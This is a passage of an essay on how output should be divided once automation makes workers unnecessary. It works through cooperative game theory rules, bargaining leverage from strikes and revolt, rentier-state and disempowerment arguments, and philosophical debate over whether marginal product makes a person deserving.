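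In a game where no group can produce anything, efficiency and symmetry give everyone zero. A worker's marginal contributions in case B are the same as in that game, so she must also receive zero. To give her anything, a rule has to depend on something besides her marginal contributions.

*Null or Nullifying Players* (van den Brink, 2007) shows that changing one of the four axioms behind the Shapley value makes equal division the only possible rule. The changed axiom gives nothing to nullifying players, whose presence reduces any group's output to zero, instead of giving nothing to null players.

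Case B, for example, can be split into separate small games, one for each group. In each game, that group produces its worth and any other group, even a larger one, produces nothing. In the game for the owner and two of the workers, the other two workers are nullifying players because any group that includes either of them produces nothing, so they receive zero. All five people together also produce nothing, so by efficiency and symmetry the owner and the first two workers receive zero as well.

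Only the small game for all five people has anything to divide. They are all in the same position in it, so each gets 200. Adding up the small games therefore gives each person 200 in case B as a whole. *Combining the Shapley value and the equal division solution* (van den Brink and Funaki, 2025) reviews several results of this type, in which similar axioms applied to different building blocks produce equal division or a mixture of the two rules.

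A nullifying player reduces the output of any group she joins to zero. The worker in case B is not one, since the machines run just as well with her present, but the axiom about nullifying players still helps determine her share. The axiom is very mild. It requires only that when such a player leaves the whole group with no output, she neither receives nor pays anything. Most of the egalitarian result comes from combining this axiom with additivity, which Serrano considers the least ethically significant of Shapley's axioms and mainly a way to simplify the calculation. The theorem shows exactly where equal division and the Shapley value differ, but it is a weak reason to prefer equal division.

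A third rule, equal surplus division, gives each player what they could make alone and divides the gains from cooperation equally. *Null, nullifying, or dummifying players* (Casajus and Huettner, 2013) shows that this rule also differs from the Shapley value by one axiom, which requires that a "dummifying" player receive only what they can make alone. Such a player's presence prevents all cooperation but leaves everyone able to produce what they could alone.

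Before automation, this rule would give each person in the workshop 20, since nobody could produce anything alone and the whole 100 came from cooperation. After automation, it gives a worker 5 in case A and 0 in case B, because the owner no longer gains anything from cooperating. Committing to share the gains from cooperation equally therefore doesn't help workers once those gains are gone.

### Rules that pay null players

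Egalitarian Shapley values give each person a weighted average of their Shapley value and an equal share of the total. With equal weights, a worker in case B gets half of 0 plus half of 200, or 100. The owner gets half of 1,000 plus half of 200, or 600.

A flat tax would give the same result. If people first received their Shapley values, a 50 percent tax would raise 500 from the owner, and dividing the revenue equally among all five would give each of them 100. In *Solidarity and fair taxation in TU games*, Casajus interprets a broader class of rules in terms of taxes on Shapley payments.

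These compromises still reward contribution. Under the Shapley value, a person's payment never falls as long as none of their marginal contributions falls. *Reconciling marginalism with egalitarianism* (van den Brink, Funaki and Ju, 2013) shows that every egalitarian Shapley value gives the same protection, but only if total output does not fall either. Suppose the machines in case B broke down and made 500 instead of 1,000. The workers would still contribute nothing, but with equal weights each worker's payment would drop from 100 to 50. Van den Brink and colleagues think this weaker protection is reasonable, since a rule can only distribute what there is.

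None of this determines how much weight equal division should have. Each worker in case B would get 2 if the weight were 1 percent and 200 if it were 100 percent. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues show how much remains undecided by replacing the null-player axiom with a weaker one. Suppose an extra source of output becomes available and one player adds nothing to it. Under their axiom, the effect on that player's payment may depend on how much the source adds to the total, but not on which of the other players can produce the extra output.

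This axiom, together with efficiency, symmetry and linearity (a slightly stronger form of additivity), allows any mixture of the Shapley value and equal division, even one with a negative weight. If equal division had a weight of minus 20 percent, each worker in case B would have to pay the owner 40. Casajus and Huettner exclude this by requiring that null players never receive a negative amount when total output is not negative. They also require that anyone who contributes at least as much as another person to every group receive at least as much as that person. Together, these requirements leave only weights from 0 to 100 percent. Choosing among them requires a moral or political judgment about how much contribution should matter.

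The solidarity value uses a random order of arrival, like the Shapley value, but pays each newcomer the average marginal contribution of everyone in the group, including the newcomer. *A Solidarity Value for n-Person Transferable Utility Games* (Nowak and Radzik, 1994) describes it as a way for those who contribute more than the average to support their "weaker" partners. *On Convex Combinations of Two Values* (Nowak and Radzik, 1996) gives an example in which two players can produce 3 together, the first can produce 1 alone, and the second can produce nothing alone. The Shapley value gives them 2 and 1, and the solidarity value gives them 1.75 and 1.25.

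If a worker in case B arrives second, after the owner, the average marginal contribution of the two is 500, so she receives 500. If she arrives last, she receives 200. Averaged over all orders, each worker receives about 136 and the owner about 457.

The table compares what a worker and the owner would get under each rule, rounded where necessary.

| Rule | Before automation (worker / owner) | Case A (worker / owner) | Case B (worker / owner) |
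|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive wage | 5 / 80 | 5 / 1,000 | 0 / 1,000 |
| Core | 0 to 5 / 80 to 100 | 5 / 1,000 | 0 / 1,000 |
| Shapley value | 8.75 / 65 | 5 / 1,000 | 0 / 1,000 |
| Equal surplus division | 20 / 20 | 5 / 1,000 | 0 / 1,000 |
| Egalitarian Shapley value, equal weights | 14.38 / 42.50 | 104.50 / 602 | 100 / 600 |
| Solidarity value | 17.22 / 31.13 | 140 / 459 | 136 / 457 |
| Equal division | 20 / 20 | 204 / 204 | 200 / 200 |

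The egalitarian Shapley value and the solidarity value give similar results in this small example but diverge in larger groups. Suppose case B had a thousand workers instead of four, while the machines still produced 1,000. With equal weights, the egalitarian Shapley value would leave the owner slightly more than half of the output. The solidarity value would leave her only about 7.50, because she would usually arrive among hundreds of people who add nothing and would receive the average of their contributions and her own. With millions of people, the solidarity value would divide the output almost equally. Nowak and Radzik themselves doubt that it suits purely economic models and think it fits better where people have friendly relations that the game does not describe.

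### The cost of paying null players

In case B, the owner can produce 1,000 alone. A division that gives her 600 is outside the core, since she would gain 400 by taking her machines and leaving. Any division that gives a worker anything is also outside the core, because it leaves the owner with less than 1,000. In case A, a worker can get more than 5 only if somebody else gets less than they could make alone.

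Before automation, paying every worker more than 5 was already outside the core, but the owner could only replace that arrangement with a cheaper one that still included some of the workers. If she had dismissed all four, she would have lost everything. In case B she needs no partner, so she will share only if she wants to or someone compels her.

Van den Brink and colleagues prove a result that helps show how much compulsion this would take. An egalitarian Shapley value equals the ordinary Shapley value of a changed game in which every group smaller than the whole can produce only a fraction of its original worth. With equal weights, the fraction is one half. The owner in case B could then produce only 500 alone, and cooperation among all five would create a surplus of 500. Her Shapley value would be 500 plus a fifth of that surplus, or 600, and each worker's would be 100.

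A penalty smaller than 500 would also keep her from leaving. She gets 600 under the agreement, so a tax of 400 on what she produces outside it would remove any gain from leaving. A tax authority could impose this without persuading her that the workers had contributed anything, as long as she could not move the machines beyond its reach.

The same paper describes a bargaining procedure that leads to egalitarian Shapley values. The players bid for the right to make proposals, and the outcome is more equal when the talks are more likely to break down. The procedure still needs enforcement, because an owner who can always fall back on 1,000 has no reason to accept 600. It can work in case B only if a breakdown would prevent her from running the machines herself.

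That depends partly on the law. A worth of 1,000 for the owner alone assumes that she may run the machines without anyone's permission. If the law instead required the consent of at least two of the four workers, she would add 1,000 only when at least two workers arrived before her. This happens in three-fifths of the possible orders of arrival, so her Shapley value would be 600. Each worker's would be 100, the same as under the egalitarian rule, although the workers would do no more work than before.

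The core would still give the workers nothing, because the owner would need only two of them and could play them off against each other. If the law required the consent of all four, the Shapley value would give everyone 200, and the core would include every division with no negative payments. In either case, the workers would no longer be null players, because they would have a say over the machines. This is a problem for any proposal to distribute control according to formal measures of contribution, because contributions depend on who already has control.

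## Bargaining leverage and how automation removes it

Workers have seldom won better pay or the vote just by arguing that they deserved them. Usually they could also threaten to withhold something that employers or governments needed. This is bargaining leverage, the power to get better terms because the other side loses something if one withdraws. It differs from a moral claim, since a kidnapper can demand a ransom he doesn't deserve, and a patient may have a strong claim to a kidney but no way to bargain for one. The two are easy to confuse because work has usually given people some of both.

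### A union and an owner

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for bargaining between two parties. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they reach no bargain. Whatever they can make together beyond the sum of those two amounts is the surplus. If they can produce T together, and would get d₁ and d₂ without an agreement, Nash's solution is the division into x and y that maximizes

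(x − d₁) × (y − d₂), where x + y = T.

The product is largest when both sides gain equally, so

x = d₁ + ½ × (T − d₁ − d₂).

Each side therefore gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the surplus. If one side is more patient or negotiates more skillfully, economists replace the half with another fraction.

Suppose the four workers in the workshop form a union and bargain with the owner as one party. The table adds a stage of partial automation to the cases from the previous section. At this stage, machines could make 80 of the 100 units without the workers.

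| Situation | Output together | Owner alone | Union alone | Surplus | Union gets | Owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Machines can make 80 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| Case B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Case A | 1,020 | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |

In case A the workers keep the 20 they could make at home, but they would have that without any bargain. They have no leverage over the owner in either of the last two cases.

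Better negotiators could not change this, because even a union that captured the entire surplus would get only the workers' group contribution, which is total output minus what the owner can make alone. That maximum is 100 without machines, 20 when machines can make 80, and 0 in case B.

Workers can lose most of their leverage to machines the owner isn't using. In the second row, the machines could stand idle while the workers made all 100 units, and the union would still get only 10, because the owner could switch the machines on during a strike.

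### Why a strike is worth more than its parts

Organized workers can obtain more than the sum of their marginal products because a strike threatens their contribution as a group. The next table shows what different numbers of strikers could get in the workshop without machines, assuming the owner and any remaining workers bargain as one side.

| Workers on strike | Output without them | Output at stake | Strikers' half | Per striker |
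|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 25.00 | 8.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 50.00 | 12.50 |

If one worker walks out, the workshop loses 5. If four walk out together, it loses 100 rather than 20, because each further departure does more damage than the last. A lone striker gets even less than the competitive wage of 5, because no other employer is bidding for her in this example.

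In the same figures, a single worker who stays halves the output at stake, which is why unions try so hard to stop strikebreaking. In case B, though, every row of the table would contain zeros, so even perfect solidarity would gain the workers nothing.

Unions have already used strikes to limit automation. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, the journalist Chris Dorrell describes how striking American dockworkers demanded a total ban on automated gates, cranes and trucks. They didn't get the ban, but they won protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters, after a strike of nearly five months in 2023, won a contract that barred studios from treating AI-generated text as source material. Both groups went on strike while their employers still needed their labor. As the forum essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* points out, a strike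 loses its force once withdrawing human labor hardly reduces national production.

### The vote as a concession

Governments can also need or fear people. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer citizens the vote to prevent revolution. They want to explain why the rich would give power to people likely to tax them, when they could have bought peace with money instead.

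In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. In some years the poor can revolt and seize the country's capital, though the fighting destroys part of it. In other years a revolt would gain them nothing. When a revolt threatens, the elite can either tax itself and pay the poor, or extend the vote and let the majority set taxes from then on.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a poor person has an income of 50 a year. The heaviest workable tax on the rich would raise it to 70, and a revolt would raise it to 60 permanently. If people value each year's income 10 percent less than the previous year's, a steady income is worth ten times its annual amount. A revolt is then worth 600, and the vote, which would secure the tax every year, is worth 700.

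The elite could instead keep power and pay the maximum whenever a revolt threatens. If a revolt threatens in half of all years, a poor person gets 70 now and can expect an average of 60 a year afterwards. This offer is worth 610, so the poor accept. If a revolt threatens in only one year out of 20, the later average is 51 and the offer is worth 529, so the poor would rather revolt and the elite has to give them the vote.

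A promise of 61 every year, worth 610, would also prevent a revolt and would cost the elite less than the vote, but nobody could hold the elite to it once the danger had passed. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that a well-organized working class is less likely to win the vote, because it threatens revolt so often that the elite has to keep paying. They suggest this may be why Germany, with the most developed socialist party of its time, built a welfare state.

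The British record fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account. Parliament extended the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent by 1927. Inequality also fell sharply between 1871 and 1901. But other explanations fit too, and Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class all played some part.

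In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a literature review for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Moritz von Knebel (2026) doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democratization. He cites research that finds little correlation across countries between democracy and how heavily armed the population is. Libyans owned many guns under Qaddafi but still needed NATO's air force to bring him down. This is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson, because their theory concerns how often the poor can organize, whatever weapons they own.

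In their model, the poor threaten to take the capital, whether or not they work with it. Automating the factories would therefore leave this threat in place, and could even give the poor more to gain from a revolt. Automated police and soldiers could remove the threat. In the example, if the poor expected less than 50 a year from a revolt, the elite would have no reason to concede votes or money.

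### Governments that live on oil

A rentier state gets most of its income from rents on a resource such as oil, rather than from taxes on its citizens. The usual argument, which goes back to Beblawi and Luciani in the 1980s, is that such a government is less accountable to its people. A government that depends on taxes gains when its citizens are educated and productive, and it needs their cooperation to collect the money. A government funded by oil can neglect its citizens, or pay them to stay out of politics.

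In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) base their forecast for AI on a comparison with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

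Their most informative comparison, from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, is between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor around 1970, each kept the same autocrat for decades, and both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

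Since the two governments had similar incomes, oil money alone cannot explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did, provided public services to win support. This fits the bargaining account, because a government that doesn't need its people's taxes may still need to keep them from revolting.

### Forecasts for an automated society

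Drago and Laine argue that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten the organization's hold on power through votes or revolt. Once AI systems do the work, the first reason disappears. States will get their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use them, and spending on schools, wages and welfare will no longer pay for itself. States that spend money on people anyway will risk falling behind rivals that spend it on AI.

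They expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and they still need people to drill, govern and fight. AI would not run out and could do all of those jobs too.

Governments now depend heavily on workers for revenue. According to Dorrell, taxes on employment supplied about 67 percent of American government revenue in 2024 and 46 percent of British revenue. Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5 percent of revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. They propose watching for these proportions to shift toward those of an oil state.

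Besides oil, Drago and Laine cite the history of technology as evidence. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so small warrior elites dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power then spread more widely. Such episodes suggest that governments value the people whose help they need, though a few broad historical patterns cannot show how strong or how fast the effect is.

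In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people influence society explicitly, through actions such as voting, striking and boycotting, and implicitly, because economies and governments cannot function without human work. They think the implicit influence is more important, and that people overlook it because it has never been absent.

The argument then covers the economy, culture and the state. Competition pushes firms to replace workers and eventually managers, which also reduces what people can spend. AI systems produce more of the stories and ideas people take in, so harmful ideas no longer need human followers to spread. A government that gets its revenue from AI has less reason to care about its citizens' skills. It also needs fewer soldiers and police officers who might refuse orders, and fewer officials who apply the law with discretion.

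This can happen without anyone planning it. Each firm or government adopts AI for its own advantage, and each adoption makes the next harder to resist, since companies that gain from automation can spend part of the profits on politics. In the workshop, the owner keeps what the workers lose, but Kulveit and colleagues also consider the possibility that owners themselves lose control, because AI systems make decisions too fast and in too much detail for anyone to supervise.

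Their evidence is mostly history and existing social science, including the rentier states and research on how the need for taxes and soldiers shaped European governments. Their claim that labor's share of American income has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century is open to question, because *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports official figures in which it fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. The fall does little harm to their argument, which depends on output collapsing without workers, as it still would have in 2019.

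Such accounts also assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes. This is a real weakness, because people would still have leverage in the early stages and could use it to slow the process down, as the dockworkers did.

Von Knebel reviews explanations for democracy's rise and asks whether each would still hold under automation. Besides fear of revolt, he considers economic growth that reduces inequality, the need for mass armies, and the need for educated workers. He finds the military explanation persuasive because rulers could raise large armies more easily when they extended political rights, and most European countries adopted universal suffrage around the time of major wars. Automated weapons would remove that reason to extend rights, and automated offices and factories would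 remove the need for a large educated workforce.

He then looks at why democracies have lasted and finds that they have tended to grow faster, win more wars and handle information better than autocracies. AI could help autocracies catch up in all three areas, especially information processing, which was a weakness of Soviet planning. He adds that cheap autonomous weapons might help citizens by spreading beyond governments and making revolt a serious threat again, though they would also reach terrorists.

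Von Knebel acknowledges that modern democracy is young, so there are few cases and many possible confounding causes. His selection of cases also matters, because he concentrates on transitions that the existing rulers started or assisted, where one would most expect the rulers to have had something to gain.

### Rich states that stayed democratic

Norway is the obvious counterexample to the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. Drago and Laine reply that Norway had a stable democracy, honest officials and working courts before it found oil. They also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

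If strong institutions can survive large oil revenues, countries that already have such institutions may keep them through automation too. But oil supplies only about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue, and the country still depends on its people as workers, soldiers and officials. Norway shows that democracy can survive when a government needs its taxpayers less, but survival would be harder if the government needed nobody's work.

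The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo raised a more basic objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Most research on the resource curse compared different countries, and countries with oil may differ in ways that have nothing to do with oil. They instead followed the same countries over long periods and found that greater reliance on resources was not associated with more authoritarian government. In many of their tests, it was associated with more democracy.

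If they are right, Drago and Laine lose much of their best evidence, and the Congo's poverty probably has more to do with its history of conflict and bad government than with its minerals. The bargaining argument would survive because it does not depend on oil. Oil revenue has replaced taxes on work in some countries, but those countries still need workers, so neither side has observed the situation that full automation would create.

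### Votes, courts and spending

People in democracies would enter an automated economy already having legal rights and the vote, which does not depend on their usefulness at work. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for companies run by AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment partly by arguing that people could still elect representatives, regulate AI and redistribute the gains.

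A vote does, however, need someone to carry out the result. Suppose the citizens vote to tax the owner in case B. Tax officials must assess what she owes, a court must rule if she refuses, and somebody must be able to seize the money. When people hold those posts, an owner who wants to ignore the law has to win over many of them. If AI systems hold the posts, the vote could still work if the systems obey the elected government, but not if they obey the owner. People would then need control of AI before their votes could count, including their votes on who should control it.

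Votes also do not guarantee a large share of the gains. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues conclude that democracy does not uniformly lower inequality, even after taxes and transfers. But their finding is about income, and voting can still give people a say over what AI systems do even if it does not equalize incomes.

Businesses also need customers, so owners might in principle support the public's income to protect their own sales. Saint-Paul (2025) examines this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, using a model in which people buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. In the model, AI replaces all skilled workers, the middle class disappears, and companies that make luxuries lose their customers.

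In a simple version with invented prices, every good sells for 1 and costs 0.50 to make. Everyone earns 10 from unskilled work, so they buy the first ten goods on the list. The owner who makes the twelfth good sells nothing. He favors a one-third tax on all profits because it would pay for a basic income of 2, which would let people afford his product too. The owner who makes the eighth good opposes the tax because he already sells to everybody.

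The owners' combined profits are 5 per customer without the tax and 4 with it, so as a group they lose by paying people to buy from them. Saint-Paul therefore finds that redistribution falls to zero if the owners set the tax rate by lobbying, because the makers of necessities can outbid the others. If a single maker of luxuries could decide alone, he would choose a basic income just large enough for people to buy his product, or try to block AI if the government could not collect enough tax.

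Even this limited leverage depends on the unskilled wage, which stays above zero in Saint-Paul's model. If it fell to zero, people in the model would buy nothing and there would be no profits to tax, because he ignores consumption by the owners. Real owners could use their machines to produce goods for themselves and each other. Drago and Laine imagine them settling Mars or living in luxury, in an economy that no longer needs ordinary customers.

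### Which leverage depends on work

| What people can withhold | Does it rest on productive work? | Effect of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Labor, by striking | Yes | Others lose no more than the cost of replacing it |
| Taxes on wages | Yes | Shrinks as a source of revenue along with the labor share |
| Service as soldiers, police and officials | Yes | Loses its force once machines can do these jobs |
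| Peace, by threatening revolt | No | Depends on weapons and surveillance |
| Spending | Only if the money comes from wages | Depends on who supplies people's income |
| Votes and legal rights | No, but enforcing them takes work | Depends on whom the enforcers obey |
| Land, compute and other property | No | May become more valuable if owners can still enforce their rights |

Several of these sources of leverage depend on each other. A revolt is more likely to succeed when soldiers refuse to fire, which is a kind of strike, and a court ruling against the government has force because police officers will act on it. Automating the economy while people still run the army and the courts would therefore leave people with much more leverage than automating everything.

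### Promises that must outlast the need for people

People have a strong bargaining position over automation for now, but whatever they obtain in return will be due later, when the other side no longer needs them. Economists call this a commitment problem. A party would gain by making a promise now, but everyone can see that it will have no reason to keep that promise later.

Suppose the machines of case B do not exist yet, and the owner needs the union's help to install them. The union and the owner currently get 50 a year each. With the machines, output would rise from 100 to 1,000, and a binding agreement could give each side its 50 plus half of the additional 900, or 500 a year. But after the installation the owner can make 1,000 alone, so if she reopens negotiations, the union gets nothing.

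A union that foresees this will refuse to help and keep its 50, even though both sides could have had ten times as much. If it has no way to stop the machines, it will lose the 50 as well. When the owner needs the workers' cooperation, being unable to bind herself hurts her too, so she has a reason to look for a promise they can believe.

Companies can make such promises sincerely and still revise them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, originally limited the profits it could keep, so that the rest would go to the world if its AI came to dominate the economy. By April 2025, according to Drago and Laine, it was changing its structure to remove the limit. Union contracts have a similar weakness, because they last only a few years and workers must negotiate the next one with whatever leverage they have by then.

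In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, when the poor can threaten revolt only rarely, they do better to demand the vote than payments, because payments stop when the threat does. Full automation might create an extreme case of this, by making the present the last period in which most people can threaten anything. By this reasoning, they should use their leverage now to get lasting control rather than settle for a promised income.

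However, the model assumes that the elite cannot take the vote away. *A Theory of Political Transitions*, a related paper by Acemoglu and Robinson, drops that assumption and lets the rich stage a coup. Coups are more tempting in unequal societies, where democracy costs the rich more. If a few people owned most of the machines in an automated economy, they would therefore have more reason to take the vote away, so it would need protection too.

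People could ask for property instead of promises. If the union received half the machines before they started running, the owner would owe nothing later. But ownership is also a legal right that someone has to enforce, and it may not preserve influence in a fast-growing economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position.

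Another possibility is to build the promise into the machines, so that they would run only with two digital keys, one held by the owner and the other by the union. Neither side could then produce anything without the other, and Nash's solution would give each of them 500, even though the workers would do no work. This would restore the workers' leverage as long as the owner could not remove the lock or build other machines without one.

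An outside enforcer could serve the same purpose by penalizing an owner who broke the agreement, much as a tax authority could keep her from leaving in the previous section. The enforcer must be strong enough to collect the penalty and have its own reasons to collect it. Acemoglu and Robinson cite North and Weingast, who interpreted the rise of the English Parliament in the seventeenth century as a commitment to keep future taxes low. A parliament in an automated society could be such an enforcer if the AI systems that enforced its laws answered to it and several independent bodies could check that they did.

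Drago and Laine would spread control more widely from the start. AI systems would serve individual users, and no single company or government would control the most powerful ones. Many parties would then have to cooperate to break a promise to the public, including some who would lose from breaking it. This protection is weaker if the parties can join forces, as rival owners might do to avoid a tax they all dislike.

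Societies could also reserve some posts for people, such as those of judges and soldiers, even when machines would do better. Those people could still refuse to help break the agreement. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits on AI mainly as stopgaps, because losing some of AI's benefits tempts firms and governments to get around the limits. A country that kept a human army might also fall behind a rival that automated its own. The two could agree to keep the same limits, but each would have to trust the other to keep observing them.

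## Whether adding to output makes a person deserving

A worker who has lost her leverage may still have a moral claim. In case B the union can't get anything from the owner, but its members could deserve part of the output if desert depends on something that automation doesn't remove. Under the contribution principle, desert depends on what a person adds to output, so workers lose this claim when they lose their leverage. Defenders of the principle therefore need to explain why adding to output should make anyone deserving.

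### The case for the principle

The usual argument has three premises. What people get out of a joint enterprise should match what they contribute to it. A worker's contribution to an economy is the benefit her work brings to others. Her marginal product, valued at market prices, measures that benefit. It follows that she deserves pay equal to her marginal product.

The philosopher Mulligan, in *Justice and the Meritocratic State*, bases the first step on research in social psychology and experimental economics, which he takes to show that people across political and cultural lines want rewards to reflect merit. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that this belief carries over so easily from simple settings to complex social questions. One such setting is the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and another accepts or refuses. The philosopher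 Behrle, in *Desert and Economic Interdependence*, adds that the experiments almost never involve people who make each other more productive, as workers in a factory do. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about most jobs, though they are good evidence about tasks where individual efforts simply add up.

Behrle rejects the argument, but he first makes the strongest case he can for its other two steps, drawing on Mulligan and on David Miller's *Principles of Social Justice* (1999). On this account, an economy exists roughly to benefit the people in it, so a worker's contribution is the difference she makes to how far others get what they want. Miller has also applied the principle to market socialism, so accepting it does not require defending private fortunes.

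Market value is only a rough measure of benefit. A plumber who mends a rich family's pipes has a larger marginal product than one who does the same repair for a poor family that needed it more, because the rich family can pay more. Behrle sets this problem aside because a defender could switch to a better measure of benefit and keep the rest of the argument.

Mankiw (2010), in *Spreading the Wealth Around*, calls his version the Just Deserts Theory. He observes that people rarely resent the millions that J. K. Rowling or Steven Spielberg earned by pleasing the public, but do resent a chief executive who fills the board with cronies, because he seems to get more than he contributed. Like Clark, Mankiw holds that an ideal competitive market pays everyone the value of their marginal product, and he concludes that one might easily say everyone in such a market gets what they deserve.

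He also argues that any group that thinks itself underpaid should be free to leave and form a smaller society, and that this freedom keeps the division of output in the core. In case B, however, only the owner could leave and still get by. That gives her leverage, but it doesn't show that the workers deserve nothing.

Mankiw's theory allows support for displaced workers, but only to the extent that other people care about them. He treats poverty relief as a public good, because most people would like there to be less poverty but would prefer that somebody else paid to reduce it.

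### Talent and scarcity

An old objection is that marginal product depends on things nobody earned. Behrle traces it to the economist Frank Knight, writing in 1923, and to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), among others. Suppose an interpreter earns a lot because she has a gift for languages and works in one that few others speak. She didn't choose her gift, and she did nothing to make the language rare. The economist Robert Solow made a similar point in a reply to Mankiw, which Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read* reprints in part. He argued that being born smart or tall can raise the market value of a person's work without making the person more deserving.

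The point about talent is weaker than it looks. If people could deserve things only on the basis of facts they also deserved, nobody could deserve anything, since even hard work depends on a body and a character that no one chose. Behrle cites a more moderate reading by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, on which unearned talents may affect pay if there is an independent reason to let them, and the three-step argument offers one. Miller and Mulligan also require equality of opportunity, which removes some unearned advantages. In *Do People Deserve Their Economic Rents?*, Mulligan goes further and argues that income from economic rents is undeserved. Economists usually define a rent as pay beyond what it takes to keep someone in a job, so part of what the interpreter earns from her rare gift would presumably be undeserved.

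Scarcity is a harder problem for the claim that adding to output makes a person deserving. If a thousand more people learn the language an interpreter works in, her marginal product falls, though she is as talented and translates as well as before. A machine that could translate would have the same effect.

### Sen and Bauer on who produced what

Amartya Sen raised a different doubt in 1982, in a review of P. T. Bauer's *Equality, the Third World and Economic Delusion*. Bauer had written that prosperous people and the resources they own normally produce the incomes they receive. Sen called this the personal production view. In extracts in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* (2014), Sen grants that marginal products are useful for deciding where to put additional resources but denies that they show how much each resource has produced.

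*Individual contribution and just compensation* (1988) notes that marginal contributions don't add up to total output except in very special cases. Behrle takes an example from the philosopher Robert Northcott. One fertilizer makes a plant grow 2 inches taller, another makes it grow 4 inches taller, and the two together add 14 inches. Removing the first would reduce the added growth by 10 inches and removing the second would reduce it by 12, so their marginal contributions total 22 inches, more than the 14 they added together. In the earlier economy of 100 workers and 100 machines, marginal contributions do add up to total output, but since neither side could have made anything alone, it would still be arbitrary to call half of the output the workers' own.

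Bauer replied to Sen in a letter to The New York Review of Books that he had never said people get their just deserts. He had said that people normally earn their incomes rather than extract them from others, and that it was "by no means obvious" why higher incomes for those who produce more should be unjust. Sen had mentioned that an Indian barber earns far less than a British one for work that may be just as good. Bauer answered that this doesn't mean anyone takes income from the Indian barber. He also asked how Sen himself would treat joint production.

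Sen responded that joint production is a central moral problem only for people who base their morality on productivity, and that Bauer had not defended the personal production view. Sen was right about this, since an income can come from honest exchange, at nobody's expense, without equaling what its recipient produced.

Behrle thinks that defenders can accept Sen's point and still keep their principle. A carpenter whose marginal product is one chair may not have built any particular chair, but her marginal product can still measure how important her work was as one cause of the workshop's output. Defenders who take this line now claim that workers deserve pay in proportion to the difference they make, rather than that they deserve what they made. Behrle's own objection is to this revised claim.

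### Behrle's magic house

Behrle measures a worker's marginal product as the output her employer would lose without her if it hired no replacement and rearranged the remaining workers and equipment efficiently. The market value of that output is her marginal revenue product.

His central example is a magic house. A hundred workers build it, each bringing a little mud or thatch, and it would have been built without any one of them. Once finished, it multiplies whatever they put inside by 100. Each worker then brings the wheat she can grow on her own. Ninety-nine of them bring one bushel each and the last brings ten, so the house turns 109 bushels into 10,900.

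Output would fall by 1,000 bushels without the last worker and by 100 without any one of the others. If people deserve rewards in proportion to their marginal product, the last worker deserves ten times as much as each of the others. Behrle finds this implausible because all but 10 of the last worker's 1,000 bushels depend on a house that everyone helped equally to build. The house could have been built without any one of them, so the building work adds nothing to anyone's marginal product, and nobody gets credit for it.

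One might answer that the house multiplies everyone's wheat equally, so its effect cancels out and ten to one is fair. Behrle replies that the workers also built the house. Each worker's bushels depend about as much on the house as on her own farming, so the builders as a group should get roughly half the credit for them. If the hundred builders share that half equally, the last worker gets about 555 bushels and each of the others about 105, a ratio of roughly five to one.

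Behrle then applies this reasoning to real economies, using Mulligan's own condition that a fact can make someone deserving only to the extent that it is about them. A television is worth little as a television without electricity, trucks to deliver it, a way to pay for it and programs to watch. If all the electricity workers or all the truckers stopped working, the labor of a woman who assembles televisions would add nothing of value. Behrle conjectures that every worker in a complex economy depends in this way on many separate groups. If the assembler depends on ten such groups and her marginal product is a, her own labor makes a difference of a to it, and so does each group's labor. The groups' contributions add up to 10a, compared with a for her own, so her marginal product is mostly about other people.

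When many people are responsible for the same output, their claims to it compete because money is limited. Responsibility itself is not a fixed quantity, since several people can each be fully to blame for the same accident.

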